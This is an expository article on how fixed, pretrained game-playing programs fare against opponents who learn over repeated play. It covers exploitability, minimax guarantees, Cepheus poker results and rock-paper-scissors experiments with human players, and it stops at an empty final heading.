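# Fixed game-playing agents against opponents who learn over repeated play

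## What a fixed game policy is and how opponents learn against it

Game-playing programs have beaten leading human players at chess, Go, poker and several video games. Many of these programs do all their learning before release and play the same way afterwards. Their opponents can keep learning. Someone who loses can play again, watch recordings of other people's games, ask friends what worked, or train a second program solely to beat the first. A program that beats every newcomer may still lose to someone who finds a weakness, and then lose the same way to everyone who hears about it. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide, has exact terms for this situation.

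### Policy, value and exploitability

A policy is the rule a player uses to choose moves. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a mapping from what the player observes to a probability for each possible action. Examples include always playing rock, rolling a die to choose a move, and a neural network that takes in a Go board and outputs a probability for every legal move.

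Rock-paper-scissors is the usual small example. A win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose one player must announce her policy in advance and her opponent then picks the most damaging reply. The highest average score she can guarantee is the maximum, over her policies, of the minimum over his. If he must announce first, her score is instead the minimum, over his policies, of the maximum over hers. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two numbers are equal in a two-player zero-sum game. This number is called the value of the game, and in rock-paper-scissors it is zero. Announcing first is therefore no disadvantage, provided that the player may randomise and reveals only her probabilities, not her next move. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that branch of machine learning, extends the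 result to longer games such as chess and Go.

A best response is a policy that earns the most against a given policy. When each player's policy is a best response to the other's, the pair forms a Nash equilibrium, so neither player gains by changing alone. The equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to pick each move at random with probability one third.

Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a set of test games for competing programs, defines it as what a best response earns against the policy, minus what the same seat would earn at equilibrium. Some papers average this over both seats, so figures from different papers are not always directly comparable. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that a strong chess program with one losing line is exactly as exploitable as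 a program that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. Exploitability gives the size of the possible loss but not how long an opponent needs to find it, which may matter more for a program on public release.

### A program that plays rock too often

If a program plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, choosing independently each round, it is easy to calculate how well its opponent can expect to do.

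| Opponent always plays | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Paper | 40% | 30% | +0.1 |
| Scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

Always playing paper is the best response, and the program's exploitability is 0.1 points a round. This edge is small, so luck can hide it at first. After 100 rounds the paper player expects to lead by 10 points, but about one time in eight she will be level or behind. After 1,000 rounds she expects to lead by 100, and the chance that she is level or behind is below one in ten thousand. The program will still play rock 40% of the time in round 1,001, whatever happened before, so she can keep playing paper without disguising it.

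A published program with a stronger bias loses about as much as the arithmetic predicts. Lanctot and colleagues collected 43 rock-paper-scissors programs, most of them from a competition that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s, and played them against one another in 1,000-round matches. One of them, R226BOT, plays 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors. Always playing rock should earn 0.4 points a round against it, and the program that did best against it took about 400 points a match. The program that chose uniformly at random lost about 1 point a match to its most successful opponent, which is noise.

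### Fixed, patched and adaptive programs

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), a study of agents that set prices against each other, describes a deployed agent's strategy as an initial policy plus a procedure for updating it. The same description applies to game-playing programs. A permanently fixed program has an initial policy and no update procedure. Developers update a patched program outside play by studying its losses, changing it and releasing it again, so it stays fixed between patches. A program that adapts online contains its own update procedure, so its opponents' moves change how it plays while it is in use.

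A fixed policy is harder to recognise when it has memory. IOCAINEBOT, the winner of the first of Billings's competitions, keeps several running predictions of its opponent's next move, some from simple counts and some from matching the recent history against earlier stretches of the match, and plays whichever strategy would have scored best so far. It therefore reacts to its opponent within a match. But the competition gave each program only the record of the current match, so a player who came back for a second match would face the same rule, starting again with no history. The policy is the whole rule for what to play after each history, and that rule doesn't change. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formally treats neural networks with frozen weights (the numbers that training sets) in the same way. Once the history counts as part of what the network observes,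 its changing behaviour is one stationary policy.

Reacting within a match does not protect a program by itself either. FREQBOT2, from the same collection, plays to beat whatever its opponent has chosen most often. An opponent who understands that rule can steer its choices, and its most successful opponent won 999 points from it in 1,000 rounds.

Whether a program with memory is fixed from one match to the next depends on when its memory resets. The agent in *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) has a fast memory that resets at the start of every match and a slow memory that takes in a summary of each finished match and lasts through a series. The slow memory lets the agent adapt across the series, whereas with the fast memory alone it would be fixed between matches.

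A player with frozen weights does not necessarily have a fixed policy. In *From Player to Master*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) left a language model's weights unchanged and trained a second model to write it a page of notes after each game. The games were six rounds of rock-paper-scissors against opponents with set strategies, and the score was rounds won minus rounds lost. Over five games in a row, the player averaged 0.43 a game without notes and 3.28 with them. Given the full record of the earlier games instead of notes, it averaged 0.02, so a program can keep everything it has seen and still learn nothing useful from it. An adaptive agent can also become fixed. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares several ways of storing past experience in limited space, one of which stops adding new episodes when the space is full. An agent that relied on that method alone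 would adapt for a while and then stop.

### Why a program that stands still is easier to learn

When both players learn, a strategy that worked earlier may fail later because the opponent has changed. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) treat this as the central difficulty of learning among other agents in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*. A player who is the only learner just has to settle on one good strategy.

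Fixing one player's policy makes the other player's learning problem easier. After the opponent moves, the program chooses its reply using probabilities that depend only on the situation, including whatever it has stored about the current game. The opponent can therefore treat the reply as a chance event, like a roll of the dice. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), which studies a seven-player board game, notes that when every other player's policy is fixed, the game becomes a Markov decision process for the remaining player. This is the standard model of a single decision-maker in an environment with unchanging rules, and researchers have many learning methods for it that don't require game theory.

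Learning to play against a fixed policy can take a much smaller network than learning against a changing one. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker that trained against its own constantly changing policy. To measure Solly's weaknesses, the researchers froze one version and trained separate challengers against it, one for each seat at the table. A compact network was enough for the challengers because the frozen version's policy didn't change.

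How fast can an opponent learn under these conditions? The simplest model is a row of gambling machines, each with its own unknown but unchanging average payout. Read each machine as a way of playing against the program. The gambler wants to find the best machine without wasting many pulls on the others. One well-known rule, UCB1, tries each machine once and from then on picks the one with the highest value of

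average payout so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the number of pulls in total and *n* the number on that machine. The second term is large for machines that the gambler has hardly tried, so the rule keeps checking neglected options, though less and less often. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues report the guarantee: the total shortfall against always using the best machine grows only with the logarithm of the number of pulls. Per pull, the cost of learning shrinks towards nothing. The guarantee depends on payouts that hold still, and against an adversary who changes them in answer to the gambler's choices even the usual way of measuring the shortfall stops making sense.

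Rock-paper-scissors is easier to learn from than the gambling machines, because seeing the program's move shows the player what all three replies would have earned. Even so, one person may not play enough rounds to detect a bias. After 50 rounds against the 40/30/30 program, a player's estimate of what paper earns has a standard error of about 0.12 points a round, which is larger than paper's actual edge of 0.1. If twenty players with 50 rounds each pool their records, the error falls below 0.03 and the bias is easy to detect. Pooling works only because all twenty played against the same policy. If the program had changed halfway through, half of the records would describe the old policy.

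In chess or poker, an opponent sees only how the program answers the line he actually tried, and most lines don't work. A crowd of players can try many lines at once, study replays of each other's games, and copy a method once it has worked for one of them. A program that wins 99.9% of its games against strangers still loses one in a thousand, and if that loss came from a real weakness, the next thousand players can learn how to exploit it from the recording.

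Opponents will not necessarily find the exact best response to a fixed policy. Timbers and colleagues estimate that two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10^160 decision points, far too many for a full calculation. The amount a real opponent wins is therefore a lower bound on what the best response would win, and a more thorough search can raise that bound. Lanctot and colleagues trained eight learners against each of their 43 programs separately, over millions of matches. The best learner won an average of 420 points a match, compared with 316 for the best opponent already in the collection.

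### Replaying a game and having a strategy

A repeatable win is a method that keeps beating a particular program when someone reuses it. There are two quite different ways to get one.

The easy way to beat a fixed program is to repeat the moves from a game that somebody won. This works if the program always answers the same moves in the same way and the game has no element of chance. PIBOT, another of the 43 programs in the collection, takes its moves from the digits of pi. No program in the collection took more than 81 points from it in a match, since none carried anything over from earlier matches. A person with a written record of one match could win all 1,000 rounds of the next.

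Replaying winning moves gains almost nothing against the 40/30/30 program. A list of 1,000 moves that each beat the program's move in one match would contain about 400 paper, 300 scissors and 300 rock. The program draws its moves afresh in the next match, so by the table above the list now earns an average of 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.01 points a round, or about 10 points over 1,000 rounds. Always playing paper wins only about 40% of rounds but earns an average of 100 points over the same number of rounds.

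Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, measured the same difference on Atari games, which in their standard test version respond identically to identical inputs. A program called the Brute stores the sequences of actions it has tried and follows the best one found so far. In Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, a neural network that learns to respond to what is on the screen. When the researchers added a 25% chance at each step that the game would repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, the Brute fell to 308 points and DQN only to 3,123. In Space Invaders the Brute dropped from 1,432 to 148, while DQN stayed at about 680. Although an Atari game is not an opponent, without randomness it is predictable in much the same way as a fixed opponent that never varies its responses.

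The developer of a fixed program can therefore stop replays fairly easily by adding a little variation to its moves. This variation does not stop a strategy that exploits a standing bias or a type of position the program misjudges. These more general strategies are the serious problem. Lanctot and colleagues note that people have found strategies that consistently beat strong programs in several games. One of their examples is OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the team video game Dota 2.

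Equilibrium play appears to block both routes. The uniformly random rock-paper-scissors player has no sequence to copy and no bias to exploit, and in a two-player zero-sum game an equilibrium strategy secures at least the game's value on average against any opponent, however well prepared. But it does not take advantage of opponents' weaknesses either. Timbers and colleagues point out that the random player only ties with one who always chooses rock. The programs that people actually face play games far too large to solve exactly, so they only approximate equilibrium, some more closely than others. Their makers may not know where they fall short, and a fixed program never corrects its weaknesses. This leaves open whether equilibrium play stays safe when only the opponent can learn.

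## What equilibrium play guarantees when the policy cannot change

In a two-player zero-sum game, a program that plays an equilibrium strategy stays safe however much its opponents learn. The proof is short, but it relies on conditions that many games don't meet, and it applies in full only to a program that plays the equilibrium exactly. A program that only comes close will lose slowly to an opponent who knows how to beat it, which can take anywhere from a couple of hours to more than a human lifetime.

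### The guarantee and its proof

Write *u*(*p*, *q*) for the program's average payoff in one game when it uses strategy *p* and its opponent uses strategy *q*. Either strategy may be mixed, meaning that it picks among moves at random with set probabilities. In this notation, von Neumann's minimax theorem is

max over *p* of [min over *q* of *u*(*p*, *q*)] = min over *q* of [max over *p* of *u*(*p*, *q*)] = *v*,

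where *v* is the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy reaches the maximum on the left-hand side, so with such a *p* the payoff *u*(*p*, *q*) is at least *v* for every *q*.

*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) describes how von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern treated announcing a strategy first as a separate game. An opponent who has worked out a released program's policy is in the same position as the second player in that game.

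Now suppose the program plays *T* games in a row, using the same equilibrium strategy *p* each time. Before game *t*, the opponent has seen everything that happened in the earlier games and may also know *p* exactly, and he uses this to choose his strategy *q*. The program then draws its moves with fresh random numbers, independent of the earlier games. Given that history, its expected payoff in game *t* is *u*(*p*, *q*), which is at least *v*. This holds for every possible history, so it also holds on average over all of them. Expectations add, so the program's expected total payoff over *T* games is at least *T* × *v*.

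The proof holds regardless of the opponent's memory, computing power or knowledge of *p*. A thousand people who share their records are no better off than one, because the program's expected payoff is still at least *v* in each game.

The value may depend on the seat. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) found that in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes and a cap on raises, the dealer's seat is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) a hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. If the players take turns as dealer, this advantage cancels out and the value over a pair of hands is zero.

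These guarantees concern average results, and actual results can be far from the average. In this form of poker, luck gives the result of a single hand a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. Over 10,000 hands this grows to about 500, so two equally good players will typically finish several hundred big blinds apart.

An opponent can also choose when to leave. If the game's value is zero and he must stop by game *T*, this doesn't improve his average, because each further game he chooses to play still has an expected payoff of at least zero for the program. But it can make his record look impressive. Suppose someone plays rock-paper-scissors against the uniformly random program and leaves as soon as he is one point ahead, or after 100 rounds if that never happens. He finishes ahead in about nine sessions in ten. In the rest he loses about nine points on average, which cancels his gains.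 Someone who counts only how many sessions he wins could mistake this for a repeatable way to win.

### A third player

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever the opponent loses goes to the program. With a third player, it may go to that player instead, and the program's equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a minimum result.

*A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker* (Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant, 2013) works out an exact example. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card from a deck numbered 1 to 4. The players act in turn. The first to bet adds one chip, and each of the others must match it or fold. The remaining player with the highest card takes the pot.

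The game has a family of equilibria. Player 1 uses the same strategy in all of them and always begins by checking, which means declining to bet. Player 2 can bluff with a 1 or a 2 anywhere from never to a quarter of the time. If he adjusts the rest of his strategy to match, all three players remain in equilibrium, but the payoffs change. The table gives average chips won or lost per 1,000 hands, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

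| What players 2 and 3 do | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 never bluffs with a weak card | −20.8 | −20.8 | +41.7 |
| Player 2 bluffs as much as the family allows | −31.3 | −20.8 | +52.1 |
| Players 2 and 3 follow different equilibria | −20.8 | −31.3 | +52.1 |

Player 1's losses are 50% higher in the second row than in the first, although player 1 has made no mistake and has no better reply. Player 2 causes this increase without losing anything by it. If player 1 were a fixed program, the other two could agree on the second row and split the extra 10.4 chips per 1,000 hands.

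In the third row, player 2 earns less than he would at any equilibrium in the family. His strategy belongs to an equilibrium in which player 3 bets half the time with the lowest card after two checks, but player 3 is using a strategy from an equilibrium in which he never makes that bet. Each player is following some equilibrium, but their combined strategies do not form one. Szafron and colleagues also identify the safest choices, which are for player 2 to bet his two weakest cards equally often and for player 3 never to bet the lowest card after two checks. These choices are safe only if everyone else keeps to strategies from the family.

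In *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017), Billingham shows the same freedom in an even smaller game, where one player can move profit between the other two without changing his own if the pot is large enough. A program can still calculate a minimum payoff for itself by treating its opponents as a single enemy, but that minimum may be very low, and an equilibrium strategy may not guarantee it. This is why Pluribus, the six-player poker program whose matches against professionals are covered in a later section, has no guarantee like the one above.

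### Payoffs that do not sum to zero

In a zero-sum game, an opponent can reduce the program's payoff only by increasing his own, but in other games he may be able to reduce it without reducing his own.

In Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other and each must either swerve or drive on. If both swerve, both score 0. If only one drives on, that driver scores 1 and the other scores −1. If both drive on, they crash and each scores −10.

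Suppose a program drives on with probability *d*. An opponent who swerves expects −*d*, and an opponent who drives on expects (1 − *d*) − 10*d*, or 1 − 11*d*. The two payoffs are equal when *d* is 0.1. If both players drive on 10% of the time, neither can gain by changing alone, and each expects −0.1 a round.

If the program's policy is fixed at 10% and the opponent always drives on, he still expects −0.1 per round, but the program expects 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.9. Over 1,000 rounds, the program expects to lose 1,900 points instead of 100. A program that always swerved would never lose more than 1 point a round, so its worst case is better than the equilibrium strategy's.

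The 10% policy is fragile because the opponent has no reason to prefer either reply. A small change gives him one.

| Program drives on | Program's and opponent's payoffs if he swerves | Program's and opponent's payoffs if he drives on |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of the time | 0 and 0 | −1 and +1 |
| 10% | +0.1 and −0.1 | −1.9 and −0.1 |
| 11% | +0.11 and −0.11 | −1.99 and −0.21 |
| 100% | +1 and −1 | −10 and −10 |

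If the program drives on 11% of the time, swerving is strictly better for the opponent, and the program makes a small profit if he swerves. If the program always drives on, he loses 1 point by swerving and 10 by driving on. If he then acts in his own interest, the program gets 1 point every round, the best score in the game.

A fixed policy can therefore be an advantage. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) analyse two-player games in which a leader commits to a strategy, possibly a mixed one, and a follower sees it and picks a best reply. They prove that the leader does at least as well as in the equilibria of the game where both choose at once. The 2016 paper on commitment gives a stronger result for games without certain kinds of ties. If both players' equilibrium strategies use every available move with some probability, the best commitment earns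 a player strictly more than that equilibrium, unless the player's equilibrium strategy also has the highest possible guaranteed payoff. Chicken meets the conditions, and the best commitment there raises the player's payoff from −0.1 to 1. In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium strategy does have the highest guaranteed payoff, so committing neither helps nor hurts.

Commitment can also help both sides. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two travellers who have lost identical luggage each name a price. Both receive the lower price, with a small bonus for whoever named it and an equal penalty for the other. Each gains by undercutting the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim the minimum. According to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, the leader's best commitment earns both players the same amount, close to the best they could reach together. That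 commitment is also close to what people do in experiments.

Whether a fixed program benefits in this way depends on how its opponents respond. If its policy will never change, a self-interested opponent has a strong incentive to learn the best reply, because he cannot influence its later play. If he expects developers to patch the program, he may do better by driving on and accepting a few crashes until they make it more cautious. The 100% policy would lose 10 points a round against an opponent who wants to do damage, or against a second fixed program that also always drives on. Von Stengel and Zamir also find that most of their conclusions about commitment fail with three or more players.

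A scoring system can make an apparently zero-sum game non-zero-sum. If a league awards three points for a win and one to each side for a draw, a decisive game yields three points in total and a draw only two. Two sides could therefore both gain by taking turns to win instead of drawing.

### Predictable randomness and changed rules

The proof also assumes that the program's random draws are fresh and private. A program can use the right probabilities and still lack both properties. Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. If a rock-paper-scissors program restarts from the same seed in every match, it will play each move about a third of the time but repeat the same sequence each match. An opponent with a record of the first match can win every round of the second, as he could against the program that read its moves from the digits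 of pi. An opponent who can predict only some of the moves gains proportionately less. If he can foresee the program's move in one round out of twenty, and the other rounds are fair, he gains 0.05 points a round on average.

In some games, optimal play doesn't require randomness. Bowling and colleagues note that Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that finite two-player zero-sum games are solvable when both players always know everything that has happened. If the game also involves no chance, there is an optimal strategy that always plays the same move in the same position. A program that has solved Connect Four or checkers can therefore be entirely predictable without being at a disadvantage. Chess and Go are also games of this kind, but their programs don't play perfectly, and a predictable program will repeat its mistakes.

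The last condition is that the agent must play the same game for which its equilibrium was calculated. Programmers have often broken this condition on purpose. Full poker was too large for the early methods, so researchers solved a simplified version that treated similar hands as identical, then used the solution in the real game. Because that solution was an equilibrium for the simplified version, its guarantee did not carry over to full poker.

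*Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the earlier article, compares two programs built on the same simplified version of poker. Hyperborean 2011, from the University of Alberta, used the equilibrium of the simplified game and had an exploitability of 106 mbb a hand in the real game. CFR-BR, from 2012, instead used the strategy from the simplified game that would be least exploitable in the real one, and its exploitability was 37 mbb a hand. Nearly two-thirds of Hyperborean's exploitability therefore came from using the simplified game's equilibrium.

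The rules also include how the winner of a match is decided. A strategy that secures the most chips on average doesn't necessarily give the best chance of being ahead after 100 hands, because a player who is behind near the end may take gambles that lose chips on average but could let him catch up. When the winner is decided this way, the minimax guarantee applies to a strategy calculated for the whole match, not to one calculated for a single hand.

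### When the program is only close to equilibrium

Suppose the program has exploitability *e* per game. The earlier proof carries over with *v* − *e* in place of *v*. Over *T* games, the program's expected total falls short of *T* × *v* by at most *T* × *e*, whatever its opponent remembers. An opponent who already knows the best response can collect that full amount without adapting, and the amount grows without limit as *T* grows.

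At first, however, luck hides his edge. If the standard deviation of one game is *s*, then over *T* independent games it is *s* × √*T*. His expected lead grows in proportion to *T*, so it eventually outgrows the luck. A normally distributed result falls more than 1.64 standard deviations below its average one time in twenty. Once his expected lead reaches 1.64 standard deviations, he therefore has a 95% chance of being ahead. This happens when *T* × *e* = 1.64 × *s* × √*T*, or

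*T* = (1.64 *s* / *e*)².

In limit hold'em, *s* is about 5 big blinds, or 5,000 mbb. Bowling and colleagues cite 50 mbb a hand as a common benchmark for what a professional hopes to win from a weaker opponent. At that exploitability, the formula gives about 26,900 hands, or 11 days of play at 200 hands an hour and 12 hours a day. At 1 mbb a hand, it gives about 67 million hands. The number of hands is inversely proportional to the square of the exploitability, so a program that is one-tenth as exploitable lasts a hundred times as long.

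The formula also applies to the rock-paper-scissors program from the previous section, which chose rock 40% of the time. Always playing paper earned an average of 0.1 points a round with a standard deviation of 0.83, so the paper player has a 95% chance of being ahead after about 185 rounds.

A lead alone does not prove that the opponent has an edge. After the number of games the formula gives, he has only an even chance of a lead so large that luck alone would produce it no more than one time in twenty. To have a 95% chance of such a lead, he needs four times as many games. He needs fewer if the effect of luck is reduced. Researchers comparing poker programs often deal the same cards twice with the seats swapped, so that neither side benefits from better cards. If this halved the standard deviation, he would need only a quarter as many games.

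The 2017 article reports the exact exploitability of a series of programs and how much each one lost in a long match against Cepheus, the nearly perfect program that came out of this research. The last column is calculated from the exploitability figures, using the formula with *s* = 5 big blinds.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb a hand) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb a hand) | Hands until a perfectly informed opponent is 95% likely to be ahead |
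|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 | 760 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 | 940 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 | 350 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 | 3,700 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 | 6,000 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 | 49,000 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | – | 69 million |

A player who folded every hand immediately would lose 750 mbb a hand. By that standard, Hyperborean 2009 had an enormous weakness, and an opponent who knew the best response would probably be ahead within two hours. But it lost less to Cepheus than the 2007 and 2008 versions did. Cepheus beat it by 18.9 mbb a hand, and at that rate would need about 188,000 hands for the same 95% chance of being ahead.

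The gap arises because Cepheus plays close to equilibrium instead of looking for its opponent's weaknesses, so it profits only from mistakes that lose money against that strategy. Hyperborean 2009 combined separately solved fragments of a simplified game, which improved its results in ordinary matches but gave no guarantee about its worst-case performance. The top competition programs also beat one another by tiny margins while differing widely in exploitability. A program's results against strong opponents, even nearly perfect ones, therefore don't reliably indicate how much an opponent built to exploit it could win.

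### Cepheus and a lifetime of poker

Two-player limit hold'em has about 3.19 × 10^14 situations where a player must act. To find a strategy for all of them, Bowling and colleagues used CFR+, in which two simulated players repeatedly play the whole game against each other. After each pass, the method records how much better every available action would have done and makes the actions that would have helped more likely next time. The computation ran for 1,579 passes over 68.5 days on 200 machines. CFR+ is a form of no-regret learning, which a later section discusses for programs that learn while people play them. In this case, all the learning took place before release, and the resulting strategy, Cepheus, is fixed.

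The researchers then calculated that the best response to that strategy would win 0.986 mbb a hand, or slightly less than one big blind every 1,000 hands.

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved". Victor Allis, who solved Connect Four, distinguished three degrees of solution. A game is ultra-weakly solved when we know its value, weakly solved when we have a strategy that secures at least that value from the start of the game, and strongly solved when we have a strategy that does so from every legal position. Bowling's team added "essentially" to mean that even a lifetime of play would not be enough to distinguish their strategy from an exact solution with 95% confidence.

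Their imaginary player plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That is 61.3 million hands. He uses the best response from the first hand and never makes a mistake. Rearranging the formula gives the exploitability at which he would have a 95% chance of finishing ahead:

1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds, or 1.05 mbb a hand.

The researchers rounded this down to 1 mbb and used it as their threshold, which Cepheus narrowly passes at 0.986 mbb. At that rate, the lifetime player would expect to finish about 60,000 big blinds ahead, with a standard deviation of about 39,000, so Cepheus would still have roughly a 6% chance of finishing ahead.

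"Essentially solved" describes what one person could detect in a lifetime of play, and it doesn't mean that a large group or a machine would find nothing to win. A thousand people who all knew the best response and pooled their results would play a lifetime's 61 million hands in 26 days. A computer could play that many without any people, and the matches between Cepheus and most of the older programs ran to two million hands each.

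In practice, the public did far worse than the limit allows. After the first article appeared, the researchers put Cepheus on a website where visitors could play it and inspect its strategy. In two years, people using 39,564 usernames played 3,564,094 hands. Cepheus won an average of 169.9 mbb a hand, with a margin of error of 5.2. If all those visitors had played the best response without error, together they would have had only about a 65% chance of being ahead, because luck would still have dominated the result.

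Most visitors didn't finish a match of 100 hands, so the overall average is a poor measure of how strong players did. The researchers took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands and split each one's hands into two sets. They ranked the players on the first set and measured their results on the second, so that luck in the ranking could not affect the measurement. Cepheus won 225 mbb a hand from the lowest-ranked fifth and 87 from the highest. Even the highest-ranked fifth lost far more through their own errors than the 0.986 mbb a hand that a player with perfect knowledge of Cepheus could have won.

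Even without trying to exploit anyone, equilibrium play won more from the best group of visitors than from any of the older programs in the comparison. A program that identified individual mistakes could have won more, but it would risk becoming exploitable itself. The section on agents that adapt during play covers ways to limit that risk.

### The time needed to find the weakness

The games-to-profit formula counts only the games played after the opponent has learned the best response. Finding it takes him additional time, and how much depends on what he can see.

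Suppose he has 100 plans and can judge them only by his results. One wins 50 mbb a hand and the other 99 break even. Testing each plan for the 26,900 hands from the formula takes 2.7 million hands, or about three years at the lifetime player's pace. Even then, if he keeps every plan whose winnings exceed 1.64 standard deviations, about five of the break-even plans will pass by luck, and the winning plan has only an even chance of passing. He could save time by dropping plans that start badly and retesting those that start well, but small edges are still slow to detect. A plan that captures half of the possible gain takes four times as many hands to detect.

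An opponent can avoid much of the work of testing replies if he sees more than the final score, as a rock-paper-scissors player does. A poker player who sees the agent's cards at the end of a hand can notice that it never bluffs in a certain situation and work out the right reply without testing it. If he has the agent's program, he may be able to calculate a good reply before playing a hand.

Limit hold'em is small enough for researchers to calculate the best response exactly, though nobody had a practical way to do so until 2011. For larger games such as Go and no-limit hold'em, *e* is unknown, so the formula can't give a minimum for how long a program will hold out. Researchers can only search for a winning strategy and report the best one they find, as they did with the Go program KataGo. If the search fails, the program may be close to equilibrium, or it may have a weakness that the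 search missed.

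## Laboratory experiments with people playing fixed and adapting programs

Psychologists can study how people search for weaknesses in a program by giving it a known one and having them play against it. Rock-paper-scissors suits this well because players start with little expertise.

Brockbank's dissertation, *Building Mental Models of Others Over Repeated Interactions* (2023), describes two such experiments, which he and Edward Vul later published as *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024). The dissertation contains the manuscript as it stood during revision, so the journal's figures may differ slightly.

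### Seven programs with fixed rules

In the first experiment, 217 students each played one game of 300 rounds against one of seven programs, assigned at random. They were told that their opponent would stay the same throughout, but not what it was. After each round they saw both moves. A win was worth 3 points, a tie 0, and a loss −1.

In these rules, shifting up means switching to the move that beats the earlier one, as from rock to paper, and shifting down means switching to the move that loses to it. Each program followed its rule in 90% of rounds and played each of the other two moves 5% of the time, so all seven were equally exploitable. A player who knew the rule could win 90% of rounds, compared with a third by guessing, and lose 5%, for an average of 0.85 points a round under the usual scoring.

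| What the program usually did | Players | Average share of rounds players won |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted up from its own last move | 32 | 66.5% |
| Shifted down from its own last move | 30 | between 59.1% and 66.5% |
| Played the move that beats the player's last move | 31 | 59.1% |
| Copied the player's last move | 32 | between 59.1% and 66.5% |
| Repeated its move after winning, shifted up after losing, shifted down after a tie | 30 | 41.3% |
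| Shifted up after winning, shifted down after losing, repeated its move after a tie | 31 | 39.7% |
| Chose its shift from the last result and its own previous shift together (nine combinations) | 31 | 34.1% |

Brockbank reports only a range for the first four rules, but his test statistics show which two rules are at the ends of that range. Players were assigned to programs at random, so the differences come from the rules rather than the players.

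Players found the four simplest rules quickly and exploited them for most of the game. Against the next two rules, they did better than chance only in the last 100 rounds. They never learned to beat the most complex rule, and their 34.1% win rate against it was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

Even the partial success against the fifth and sixth rules may not mean that players understood them. In the last 100 rounds, they won more often than chance only after a tie. Brockbank suggests that a simple habit could produce this result. Suppose a player always chooses rock against the program in the fifth row. After a tie, the program shifts down to scissors and she wins. After losing with scissors, it shifts up to rock and they tie again, so all her wins in this cycle follow ties. The cycle continues until the program departs from its rule and happens to play paper. Having won,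 it keeps playing paper and usually keeps winning until she changes her move. Always shifting up produces the same cycle against the program in the sixth row.

Brockbank left out one simple rule, playing the move that loses to the player's last move. Anyone who chose rock every time would have beaten it without noticing a pattern, so it couldn't test what people can detect. In a released program, though, players could easily find this weakness by accident and tell others about it.

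### Programs that adapted during the game

In the second experiment, 192 other students each played 300 rounds against one of eight programs that tried to predict their moves. Each program kept a running count of one kind of regularity in the player's moves, predicted the most frequent continuation, and played the move that would beat it. When two predictions were equally likely, it picked one at random.

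| What the program counted | Number of counts | Who came out ahead on average |
|---|---|---|
| The player's shifts from her own last move | 3 | Players (17 of 21 were ahead) |
| The player's shifts from the program's last move | 3 | Players (22 of 26 were ahead) |
| Her move after each of her own last moves | 9 | Neither |
| Her move after each of the program's last moves | 9 | Players |
| Her shift after a win, a loss or a tie | 9 | Neither |
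| Her move after each pair of last moves, hers and the program's | 27 | Program |
| Her move after each pair of her own last two moves | 27 | Program (ahead of 16 of 20) |
| Her shift after each combination of last result and her own last shift | 27 | Program (ahead of 22 of 26) |

"Neither" means that the average difference was too small to distinguish from luck. People could avoid or even punish a program's use of simple regularities in their play, but not its use of complex ones.

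People facing one of the simplest of these programs, which counted their shifts from its last move, tended to favour a particular shift from their own last move. To test whether this habit could explain their wins, Brockbank simulated 1,000 players who always made the same shift. About 36% finished 40 to 80 wins ahead over the 300 rounds, most of the others finished level, and roughly 10% lost every round. The habit therefore works only for a player who drops it when it fails. A similar simulation did not explain how people beat the program that counted shifts from their own last move.

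Like the contest programs with memory described earlier, these programs followed a fixed rule and started afresh in each game. Unless two predictions tied, a player who kept the same counts could work out the program's next move exactly and win nearly every round. In principle, this made them easier to exploit than the seven fixed-rule programs, which made an unpredictable move in one round out of ten.

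The two experiments used different groups of students and different rules, so they don't measure how much adapting protects a program. Each supports firm comparisons only among its own programs.

### Settling into a winning pattern

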